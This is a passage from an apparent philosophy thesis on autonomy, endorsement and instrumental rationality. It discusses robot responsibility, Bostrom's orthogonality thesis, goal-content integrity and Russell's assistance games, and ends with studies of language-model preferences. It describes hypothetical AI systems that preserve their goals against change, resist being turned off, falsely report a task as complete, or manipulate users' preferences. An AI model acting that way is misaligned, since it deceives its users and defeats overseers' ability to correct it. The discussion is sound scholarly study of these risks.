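Any condition on how an agent acquired her ends faces the objection that all ends have causes the agent did not choose. Nobody chooses to have a sweet tooth, and people who love music often had parents who played it at home. Requiring that an agent choose her ends doesn't avoid the objection, because she would choose them on the basis of earlier values, and she can't have chosen all of those. If unchosen causes made an end irrational or alien, no one would have any rational ends or ends of her own.

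Historical theorists therefore need a narrower criterion, and many of them appeal to bypassing. Fischer says that others must not have installed the process behind an agent's behaviour in ways that bypass or replace the agent. Beth's dean first tried to persuade her, which left her to judge his arguments. The brainwashers then gave her new values without giving her anything to assess. This difference is real, and theorists can draw it without requiring agents to have chosen all their values.

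But many harmless ends, such as an enthusiasm for birdwatching, also arise without any judgement. Someone could reply that these ends at least develop alongside a person's other values, which can counteract or support them. If so, the agent's judgement only needs a chance to affect the end at some point, which could be after the end appears. Mara would then have no special problem as long as she can still reject her aim. Mele's condition implies something close to this.

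Philosophers also disagree about whether bypassing requires another agent. Suppose that Mara's aim came from a fever that happened to affect her brain exactly as the intruders did. Robyn Repko Waller would treat the two cases differently, because she thinks that people deserve less blame or praise for an action if someone else intended them to do it and intervened to bring this about, unless they deliberately got that person to intend it. Mele's condition doesn't require the compulsion to come from an agent. The fever and the intruders leave Mara equally able or unable to reject her aim, so Mele's position seems better as an account of self-government. But a fever can't share the blame for what Mara does, so Waller's position may explain why we hold manipulators responsible for what their victims do.

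Bypassing comes in degrees, too. An advertisement can inform people, play on their insecurities, or do both. A cult may give its members arguments while depriving them of sleep and friends who might disagree. There is no precise point where the members' judgement stops contributing, so we shouldn't expect a precise answer about whether their ends are their own.

### Four verdicts

The table lists verdicts on four agents who pursue their ends effectively. Some entries apply a view to a case its defender didn't discuss. Pereboom would say that none of the four is responsible if determinism is true.

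| Agent | Coherent | Has reason to act | Self-governing | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Yes | Yes, if desires give reasons; otherwise only if the collection has some value | Mele: not if she cannot shed the aim. Frankfurt: not until she wants it to move her | Mele: not if she cannot shed the aim. Frankfurt: probably, since she does what she wants |
| Beth | Yes | Yes | Mele: no. Frankfurt: yes | Mele: no. Frankfurt and Watson: yes |
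| Radio man | Yes, when he takes the means he believes necessary | Quinn, and Smithies and Weiss: no. Simple desire-based theories: yes, if his state is a desire | Watson: no. Frankfurt: only if he wants the state to move him | Probably, if he could stop himself |
| Rum buyer | Yes about means, but his intention conflicts with his judgement | Some, but he thinks the reasons against are stronger | Watson: no. Frankfurt: not if he wants to resist | Yes on most views |

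Of these four, only the rum buyer has attitudes that clash, and nobody has interfered with him. Beth has been through the worst interference, but her attitudes fit together perfectly. Someone who thinks Beth is irrational therefore can't be using "rational" to mean just having coherent attitudes or good reasons, because she has both.

### Robots and manipulated agents

Beth lost something when the brainwashers changed her, because she had spent years refining values of her own. A purchasing program may have had no goals before its makers gave it one. Its makers did not override its judgement, because it had none. Whether it can still resemble a manipulated person depends on what is wrong with manipulation.

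Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots are relevantly like manipulated people. They first compare robots to groups such as companies, which some philosophers regard as agents. Because a group always remains under its members' control, it is unfair to hold the group itself responsible. This argument doesn't cover robots, because they can come to act without continuous human control.

They also avoid the usual strategy of naming a capacity that robots lack, such as emotion or the ability to suffer, because engineers can always promise to build it into the next model. Instead, they suppose that engineers have succeeded. Their imaginary robots are conscious, have emotions, reflect critically on their values and adopt the ones that they think reasons best support. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that such robots might still not be responsible:

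1. A robot needs some objective to do anything at all, including learn.
2. Its makers supply that objective, and the robot cannot shed it.
3. An agent does not authentically hold a value that it cannot shed, unless it arranged this itself.
4. An agent is not autonomous or responsible when it acts on values it does not authentically hold.
5. So the robot is not responsible for what it does because of its objective.

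Mele had already considered agents with no earlier values. He imagined a devil who creates someone with unsheddable values. The devil hasn't bypassed this person's control over her mental life, because she had none when he made her. Mele still counts her values as compelled, and Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in the same position. They contrast robots with a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years the killing disturbs him, and he gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä doubt that a robot could change its basic values like this.

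They don't think learning helps the robot. A robot trained by reinforcement learning may behave in ways that surprise its designers, they say, but it learns by trying to maximise a reward function the designers wrote. They use Dennett's intentional stance to treat this function as something the robot wants. That step is doubtful, because a trained system need not pursue the goal its engineers wrote down. The CoinRun agent, for example, ignored the coin its designers wanted it to collect. The system may still have a goal it can't shed, but we would need evidence from its behaviour or internal workings to know what that goal is.

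The strongest reply to Hakli and Mäkelä is that designed agents and ordinary people don't differ in any relevant way. Evolution gave us hunger and a fear of pain before we could judge whether to have them, and most of us can't shed them. Hakli and Mäkelä can't exclude these values by saying that only another agent can compel us, because they accept Mele's view that compulsion need not come from an agent. So if built-in values that can't be shed prevent robots from being responsible, they seem to prevent people from being responsible too.

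Mele's own later work supports this reply. He describes a goddess, Diana, who assembles a human embryo in a deterministic universe because she has worked out that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do something she wants done. Ernie will have excellent self-control and will decide to do it after thinking rationally. Mele suggests that people who think determinism is compatible with responsibility should see no significant difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that Ernie may be able to revise his values and their robots can't. This is a good answer, but it means the robots' problem is that they can't change their goals, not that someone designed them.

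In their 2019 article *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä deny that determinism is the problem. They say an agent can be autonomous in a deterministic world if its choices result from its own authentic goals and values. *Artificial Moral Agency* objects that this doesn't answer Fischer, who already accepts that autonomy depends on history and still thinks designed agents can have authentic goals. To answer him, Hakli and Mäkelä need a condition on history that people meet and robots don't.

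The thesis proposes one, drawing on work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. They look for the "causal source" of an action, which is roughly the earlier factor that most reliably affects, across a range of circumstances, whether the action happens. If someone goes home because she decided to, the source is normally her decision, since she would have stayed out if she had decided to. If a determined kidnapper would have taken her home whatever she decided, the source lies with him. According to the thesis, an agent isn't autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is the causal source of it. Diana is the source of what Ernie does, at least if she designed him to perform all of his actions. Evolution isn't an agent, so it doesn't undermine anyone's autonomy, and an ordinary upbringing is the source of only some of a person's actions.

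On this proposal, most designed systems aren't autonomous, but one could be if engineers let a random process or simulated evolution produce its goals, so that no person's action is the causal source of what it does. Oddly, if one team writes a program line by line and another team's simulation happens to produce the same program, only the second copy could be autonomous, even though both would behave identically and have the same ability to revise their goals. Watson would say that a difference in origin can't matter this much when the agents are otherwise the same. The second team's actions may also still be the causal source of what its program does, since people chose which programs the simulation would keep.

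Gudmunsen (2025) argues in *Designing responsible agents* that designed agents can be responsible on all the mainstream theories of responsibility, although some theories set conditions that are much harder to meet than others. On Frankfurt's view, engineers would only have to give the system the right structure of attitudes, which might itself be difficult. A historical theory would also restrict how they could give the system those attitudes.

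Some philosophers criticize the designers. Bartek Chomanski discusses artificial people whose makers program them to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans. He thinks the makers act manipulatively, because they leave these people only one realistic career and ignore these people's capacity to reason about it. This could be true even if the servants were responsible for what they did, just as the dean would have wronged Beth whether or not she was responsible for what she did afterwards.

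Hakli and Mäkelä's argument from history also does not rule out instrumental rationality in robots. They report wide agreement that robots can make decisions and plan if they have beliefs, desires and intentions, and nothing in the argument counts against this. If one of their imaginary robots failed to intend a means it believed it had to intend, its attitudes would clash just as Mara's did at the auction, even if an engineer chose its end and the robot could never want anything else.

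## Whether a more rational machine would question a fixed objective

Hakli and Mäkelä's imaginary robots reflect on their values but can't abandon the objective their makers gave them. This limit might weaken as machines improve. People who think hard about their lives sometimes give up a foolish ambition, so a machine that thought much better than people do might give up a foolish objective. That depends on what makes one machine more rational than another, and on what could cause a machine to change its objective.

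### The standard model

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) calls the usual way of building such machines the "standard model". People design systems to optimise a fixed, known objective. The designers decide what counts as success, and the machine searches for the actions that best achieve it. For a chess program, success may be winning the game. For the purchasing program, it is owning every issue of the newspaper. A better machine finds better means to its objective, but it is not designed to assess the objective itself.

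Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, mention AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises whatever reward function its designers give it and has no procedure for revising that function. They also quote Vassend's remark that even decision theorists seem to have completely neglected the possibility of updating a utility function, although nothing in the formal theory rules it out.

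Russell thinks the standard model is becoming untenable because designers can rarely state an objective completely and correctly. He compares them to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that. In his lecture slides, he gives the example of a social media system designed to maximise clicks. It can get clicks by learning what people want, as its designers might expect, but also by changing people to make them more predictable. A more capable system would change people more effectively. If greater intelligence also led machines to question their objectives, they might correct such mistakes for us.

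### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't assume a more rational machine would question a fixed objective. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. A machine far more intelligent than any human might have as its only final goal counting the grains of sand on a particular island, calculating the digits of pi or making as many paperclips as possible.

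Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means. He avoids the word "rationality" when stating his thesis because some philosophers use it in a more demanding sense. For example, Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those that will occur on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning for what he does care about.

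Arbital's online reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* supports the thesis with a thought experiment in which aliens offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could figure out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat and do useful research. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could make the same plans. Armstrong adds in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who denies the thesis must think there is some goal that even a rich and highly motivated society could not achieve.

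These arguments show that making paperclips poses no special planning problem. They are weaker evidence that a highly intelligent mind could want paperclips for their own sake, because the people working for the aliens do it for money, and they can see the point of money. Arbital concedes that a strong version of the thesis would be false if only an agent that was bad at reflection could fail to notice that paperclips are pointless.

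The thesis is also easy to confuse with several claims that its defenders don't make:

- **All goals are equally likely.** *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this from the claim that few combinations of intelligence and motivation are impossible. A goal could be possible for a superintelligence but very unlikely to arise from any method that engineers would use.
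- **Designers can easily give a machine whatever goal they like.** Bostrom says only that the combinations are logically possible.
- **Every design can have every goal.** Arbital notes that it would be hard to make AIXI care about diamonds in the outside world, because its formula refers only to its own sensory data.
- **There are no exceptions.** Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that keeping track of them would cripple the agent.
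- **No goal is better than any other.** Müller and Cannon include this in their summary of Bostrom's view, but whether a machine could want paperclips is a separate question from whether paperclips are worth wanting.

### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon are interested in the thesis because of its role in an argument that AI threatens human survival:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
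2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise concerns general intelligence, the human kind and more of it. The second concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If so, the argument is invalid. It would still be invalid if general intelligence included instrumental intelligence, as it may, because orthogonality would then hold only for the instrumental part.

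The argument could be repaired by giving "intelligence" the same meaning in both premises. Suppose it means general intelligence. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether this was a good way to spend her life, and she might stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with far greater abilities than humans couldn't do the same, so they doubt that orthogonality holds for general intelligence.

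Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, has a great deal of it but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world. Müller and Cannon imagine an improved version, "AlphaGo+++", which realises that it can't win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Defenders of the risk argument assume that it could have these thoughts without ever concluding that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

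Their own comparison of a foot soldier with a general suggests how to draw it. The foot soldier looks for ways to carry out his orders, while the general continually reconsiders what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The general is more flexible, but she gives up the battle *for the sake of* the war, which remains her goal throughout. Orthogonality allows an agent to revise its subordinate goals as often as it likes. In another of their examples, an adult lets a child win at chess so that they both enjoy the game. The adult can step back from winning because he also cares about the child, but a machine with a single final goal has no comparable concern that would let it step back from that goal.

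### Häggström's reply

Müller and Cannon list four things that a defender of orthogonality might say about intelligent agents and their goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers each of them:

- **They can't reflect on their goals.** He rejects this, since a superintelligence could by definition do any thinking that humans can.
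- **They can reflect but wouldn't.** They would often reflect on their subordinate goals. It's an open question how often they would reflect on their final goals, and the answer may depend on their design.
- **They would reflect but never revise.** He thinks this is nearly right.
- **They would revise but not act on the revision.** He rejects this too, because an AI's goals just are what it acts to achieve.

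His case for the third option starts from the observation that one needs a standard to decide whether one goal is better than another. Suppose something prompts a paperclip maximiser to consider whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so its standard is still the number of paperclips. It therefore compares how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and keeping the old goal usually leads to more.

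Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser will switch to preserving ecosystems. It also threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it can find if the maximiser refuses. The maximiser switches because that leads to more paperclips.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip-maximising machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal for that reason. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but something like maximising paperclips until a worthier goal came along. But one could redescribe any change of mind in this way, including when people give up ambitions they once held for their own sake. Häggström later acknowledged that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes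 that such stable final goals are possible.

He also answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++. A thought can be "accessible" to a machine in the sense that the machine can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the machine can come to believe it. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to believe so. It could also consider whether killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, then the killing has zero utility when all else is equal, including the number of wins, and the machine would be right to reject the claim.

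This depends on defining "utility" in terms of the machine's own goal, but Häggström doesn't need that assumption. If "utility" is defined in terms of suffering instead, the machine could agree that killing everyone would be very bad by that measure and still not care. So the dispute is about whether such a belief could motivate the machine.

### Whether a superintelligence must be moral

Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* makes the same distinction between understanding and motivation. A superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions and write excellent papers on ethics, yet have no interest in doing what it morally ought to do. If it wants only paperclips, it normally has no motive to change its goals to fit its moral knowledge.

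Peter Railton has suggested, partly because of evidence about psychopaths' cognitive deficits, that the two may be harder to separate in practice. A system that learns to respond properly to evidence might also have to learn to respond to ethical considerations, and engineers might be unable to remove the second ability without damaging the first. Dung replies that both are still abilities, and that a system can recognise what is right without wanting to do it. That seems correct about recognising, but Railton's word is "responsiveness", which may include being motivated by ethical considerations. If he means that, his suggestion is an empirical challenge to the idea that capable machines are likely to be indifferent to morality, although it doesn't show that such machines are impossible.

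Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, can make a more ambitious case against orthogonality. If Parfit is right that it is irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, then a fully rational person would see that pain is just as bad on a Tuesday and come to care about it. By the same reasoning, a fully rational machine would see that paperclips aren't worth pursuing and stop making them.

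Realism alone doesn't support this conclusion. Häggström says the conclusion also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truths and would act on them once it had. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41 per cent favoured internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them or give them reasons to act, while 45 per cent favoured the opposite view. Dung thinks realists are particularly likely to reject internalism, so fewer specialists probably accept both views than the separate figures suggest.

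Even a strong form of internalism may not help. An "amoralist" might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but is completely unmoved by it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but deny that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends, because on their view a sincere judgement would move him. Similarly, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung says, is not comforting.

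A realist could answer that such a machine is missing something important and so isn't fully rational. Bostrom can accept this, since his thesis is about instrumental rationality. The machine would also act the same way whether or not we call it fully rational, unless what it lacks makes it worse at achieving its goals. Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Häggström notes that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a moral superintelligence might replace humans with matter arranged to feel more pleasure.

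Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there are possibilities between these extremes. If machines revise their goals over time, orthogonality suggests that they could settle on almost any goal, while the Tall Order suggests that they would all settle on the same one. They might instead settle on one of several goals, depending on where they started. Designers would then have some choice about a machine's final goal, but less than orthogonality implies.

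### What the two sides assume

Müller and Cannon assume that general intelligence includes the ability to assess goals, and that the assessment can change what an agent pursues. Their evidence is that people do this. But when people change their goals, they usually have other ends to judge them by, so the human case doesn't settle what an agent with only one end would do.

Häggström, by contrast, assumes that an agent can judge its final goal only by that goal itself. Dung says defenders of orthogonality make a related assumption, that a superintelligence can be motivated only by what contributes to the goals it already has. Both assumptions are close to Hume's view that reason can't move anyone without a passion.

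Bostrom's thesis doesn't require Hume to be right about every agent. Even if beliefs about what is good can sometimes motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to overpower them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs. It might also be so unlike a human that it has nothing we would call beliefs and desires. Bostrom needs only one of these possibilities to show that an intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but Häggström and Dung need more to conclude that a machine with a bad goal would usually keep it.

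In response to the human evidence, Dung says that people may not revise their most basic goals either. They don't reconsider whether to want food and oxygen, and perhaps those drives are the proper comparison with a machine's final goal. But some people fast to the point of death for a cause, so even a basic drive doesn't always decide what they do. Dung also suggests that AI may differ from people because engineers often train systems by reinforcement learning, which can produce great skill at maximising almost any reward function. For example, systems playing video games have found ways to collect points by moving in circles. But the CoinRun agent showed that a trained system need not have the goal its designers intended. Dung also leaves open whether almost any reward function could produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

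### Protecting a goal

If a machine can foresee that its goals might change, it may try to prevent the change. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and argues that most agents have an instrumental reason for it, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later. He built on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, who predicted that advanced AI systems would have basic tendencies, including self-preservation, unless their designers counteracted them.

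Arbital illustrates the argument with Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If someone offered him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he would expect people to die as a result. His future self would approve of the deaths, but that gives him no reason to take the pill now. A paperclip maximiser would similarly refuse to become an agent that cared about people instead.

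Bostrom recognises that an agent may sometimes have reason to change a final goal. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it. Other agents might reward it for changing. It might have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard a part of its utility function that took a lot of memory to store and was almost certain never to matter. People change their goals too. Someone who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting that she will come to value the child for its own sake.

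But these are exceptions to a general tendency. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found that instrumental rationality biases them towards choices that preserve those desires.

### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. The debate about their paper includes the case of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. On Monday nobody had offered her any, so she hadn't failed to eat it. On Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she wasn't failing to take the means to it. She doesn't seem to have been instrumentally irrational at any time.

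A critic replied with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose that goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She knows this but doesn't press it. The critic argues that Marian is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall then and fails to take a necessary means to it. Southan and his co-authors answer that instrumental rationality doesn't prohibit agents from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have by the time they fail.

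Suppose Mara is offered a pill on the night before the auction. If she takes it, it will erase her interest in old newspapers while she sleeps, and she will stay at home. If she refuses it, she has a 60 per cent chance of completing her set. Another pill would replace her aim with a wish to own just one old newspaper, which she already does. The value of each choice depends on which aim we use to judge it. If achieving an aim has a utility of 1 and failing to achieve it has a utility of 0, the expected utilities are as follows:

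| Choice | Judged by her present aim | Judged by the aim she will have tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both pills | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Take the pill that erases her aim | 0 | No aim to judge by |
| Take the pill that makes her aim easy | 0 | 1 |

If Mara maximises expected utility by her present aim, she must refuse both pills. If she judged each future by the aim she would have then, she would take the second pill, and she would always welcome a change that made her easier to satisfy. Neither method supports erasing the aim. But Southan's point is that if Mara erases her aim, she will have no aim tomorrow that she is failing to achieve. He says the paper isn't about what would satisfy an agent most, and that he isn't predicting machines will abandon their goals.

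Means-end coherence helps show where this is right, since Mara can satisfy it by giving up her end. If she decides tonight not to complete the set, she can take the pill without incoherence, perhaps to keep the interest from coming back.

But suppose she hasn't made this decision, or can't because only the pill can remove her aim. As she swallows it, she intends to complete the set and believes that she will do so only if she now intends to refuse the pill, yet she doesn't intend to refuse it. She is incoherent tonight, just as she was when she didn't intend to post the registration form, even though she will be coherent in the morning. So the timing objection shows that an agent may give up an end, but not that it may sabotage an end it still intends to achieve.

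How much this matters for machines depends on what their goals are like. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and an agent can revise an intention. In the standard model, a goal is a utility function over future outcomes, which the machine can change, if at all, only by taking some action. The machine evaluates that action by its current function, like any other, so it will normally decide against the change.

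Even if a machine could revise its goals as people revise their intentions, we'd need to explain why it would. Mara might take the pill because she wants to keep her savings and spend her weekends with her sister. A machine that wanted only newspapers would have no competing interests. It might instead have what Southan and his co-authors call "ends-rationality", the capacity to assess ends rationally. They assume it doesn't, because people who expect machines to protect their goals usually accept orthogonality too. So their argument removes a supposed barrier to abandoning a goal but doesn't give the machine a motive to abandon it.

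### Approving a goal by its own standard

If a machine considers changing its goal but uses the goal itself as the standard, its decision to keep the goal is very weak evidence that it has endorsed it. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible and one that wanted as few as possible would each normally approve of its own goal and reject the other's. Still, a machine that has considered an alternative has done more than Mara had when she woke up.

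The approval can also change for reasons unrelated to the goal's merits. Häggström's maximiser stops approving of its goal when another AI threatens to destroy its paperclips unless the maximiser gives up that goal. It hasn't discovered anything wrong with wanting paperclips, and it would have kept the goal if the other AI had demanded that instead.

If we grant that such a machine has attitudes, it could easily satisfy Frankfurt's account of endorsement. It wants its goal to move it to act, since that leads to more paperclips, and Frankfurt doesn't require a second-order volition to have any particular basis. It may also be wholehearted, because it has no inclination to change. Bratman's account requires a policy of treating paperclips as a justifying consideration in its reasoning. A machine that planned its whole future around paperclips could have such a policy, which would organise its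 activity over time more thoroughly than most people's policies organise theirs.

Watson's account is harder to satisfy. The machine has concluded that keeping the goal will produce more paperclips, but it hasn't judged that paperclips are good. Defining "good" for this machine as "leading to more paperclips" wouldn't help, because valuing paperclips would then be the same as wanting them, and Watson's account depends on the difference. The machine doesn't satisfy Korsgaard's account either. On her view, a reflective agent asks whether to treat an impulse as a reason at all, but the machine is already treating its goal as a reason when it asks whether to keep it.

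People can make the same mistake. If Mara asked only whether giving up collecting would help her complete her set, she would correctly answer no, but she would learn nothing about whether the set was worth completing. To find out, she would have to judge the collection by a standard it could fail to meet, such as what it adds to the town's history or how it affects her sister. Those standards have origins of their own, and some may be mistaken, but they can at least lead her to a different answer.

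### A machine that is uncertain about its objective

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes to replace the standard model with a design based on three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

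Russell calls the resulting interaction an "assistance game", in which the machine's best strategies include deferring to people and asking their permission. Suppose Mara gets a purchasing program of this kind. It sees her bid on newspapers, infers that she probably wants them, and asks before it spends her savings on a rare one. If she hesitates, it learns something about how much the collection matters to her. If she tells it that she has lost interest, it stops buying, whereas a program with the fixed objective of completing her set might treat her change of mind as an obstacle.

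This program can revise aims that designers would have fixed under the standard model, but its highest-level aim is still fixed. It is uncertain what people prefer, though not whether to satisfy their preferences. Similarly, someone who has resolved to buy her friend a present he will like may change her mind many times about what to buy without questioning the resolution. If the program considered whether to serve human preferences at all, it would presumably decide by how well each option served those same preferences.

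But if people came to prefer that Russell's program have a different highest-level aim, its present one would count in favour of letting them change it. A paperclip maximiser would allow such a change only if it led to more paperclips. Russell's program can therefore accept correction without having any view of its own about what is worth pursuing, because it leaves that question to people, whose answer may change.

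Its designers would still have to decide which preferences count. Mara's bids are good evidence that she wants the newspapers, but they don't show whether she would approve of wanting them if she knew how the desire began. If the program serves the desires behind her present behaviour, it will help her pursue an aim that strangers implanted in her. If it serves what she would want on reflection, its designers must specify what kind of reflection matters, and accounts of endorsement differ on that. The program might also change her preferences instead of satisfying them, as the social media system did. It could realise her preferences more fully by persuading her to want only the issues she already owns, and like Elster's fox, she might then have no complaint.

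## What current AI systems show about coherence and endorsement

We can stipulate what the paperclip maximiser and Russell's cautious assistant want, but not what today's language models want, if they want anything. Language models are neural networks that learn to continue text, and companies now use them to write software, answer questions and carry out errands.

### Four things called an objective

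Suppose the company replaces its purchasing program with an agent built on a language model and tells it to complete the set of newspapers. Four things could then be called the agent's objective:

- what its developers intend, such as honest and useful help with whatever a customer asks
- the quantity that training increases, which is first the accuracy of the model's predictions about text and later the scores that human raters or automatic checks give its answers
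- the aims, if any, that explain what the trained model does
- the instruction it receives in use, which here is to complete the set

In the old program these nearly coincided, because an engineer wrote the objective into the code and the program used it to choose its bids. In the new agent they can differ. Suppose it buys a reprint of the last missing issue and reports that the set is complete. It has disobeyed the instruction and disappointed its developers. But if raters liked confident reports of success, it may have done just what earned high scores in training. And if it aims at approval, it may have made no mistake by its own standard.

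Training also doesn't store the score inside the model. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that engineers write the algorithm that governs training, but not the concepts and rules that the model ends up with. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in whatever direction improves the score. This could produce a single stable aim or a large collection of habits, each of which helped in some kind of situation. A language model therefore may or may not contain a fixed objective, and researchers have to look for one in what the model does.

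### Choices that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each outcome.

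They fitted these counts with a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average is one unit higher and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

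The largest models' choices fitted this picture well. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like Mara's preferences among March, April and May. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce circles a quarter of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles at their expected utility and to valuing intermediate situations by where they would probably lead. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

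This is evidence of coherence, and it avoids the problem of the trivial utility function. Mazeika and colleagues assigned utilities to outcomes, then tested them on choices they had not used in the fitting, so the predictions could have failed. The utilities fit smaller models' choices less well.

But the method assumes part of what it is meant to find, because a model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express indifference or say that two outcomes are hard to compare. This matters for the most striking result, that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the same countries using a scale with a neutral midpoint, and GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the midpoint, GPT-4o again ranked some countries above others.

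Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking largely results from how the question is asked. Training may also have produced the neutral answers, by teaching the model that neutrality is the acceptable reply. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked outright. The two experiments also measured different things, since one averaged ratings and the other estimated how many lives the model would exchange. Still, if GPT-4o expresses no view whenever it has the option, the ten-to-one figure is poor evidence that it has a settled view about whose lives matter more.

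### The same choice in a different task

Small changes to a questionnaire can substantially change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted models' answers to opinion surveys by more than the typical difference between countries. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that presenting a moral choice in several phrasings reveals inconsistencies that testing only one would miss.

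Language models' forced choices between two outcomes are more stable when researchers reword the question than when they change the task the model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script, and also with no task. In a test about countries, changing the task made a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons for one model, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30.

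They then repeated a smaller version of the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The broad order barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Models ranked saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above being in debt. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. In school essays, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did not do so for any region in news articles, in Reddit posts or with no task.

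Trhlik and colleagues give a reason to expect this. A language model learns from text by people with very different values, and they argue that later training changes its style more than the values it picked up. But they acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a change in what a model prefers from a change in what it thinks the user expects. The model may be writing for its reader, as a student might when she argues in an essay for a policy she would vote against. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task and the smallest model was the least sensitive. This might mean that better models have less stable preferences or that they are better at writing for an audience.

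People's choices depend on context as well. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that the average model is more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggests pleasure, such as by calling the purchase a treat, as when it suggests practical use. Human shoppers show the same effect, so we can't deny that models have preferences just because their choices shift with the setting, though these shifts do count against the idea of one fixed utility function. We could keep that idea by treating "a life saved, in a school essay" as a different outcome from "a life saved, in a news article", but the same move made Herb's circular preferences about shares look consistent.

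### Preferences that don't motivate

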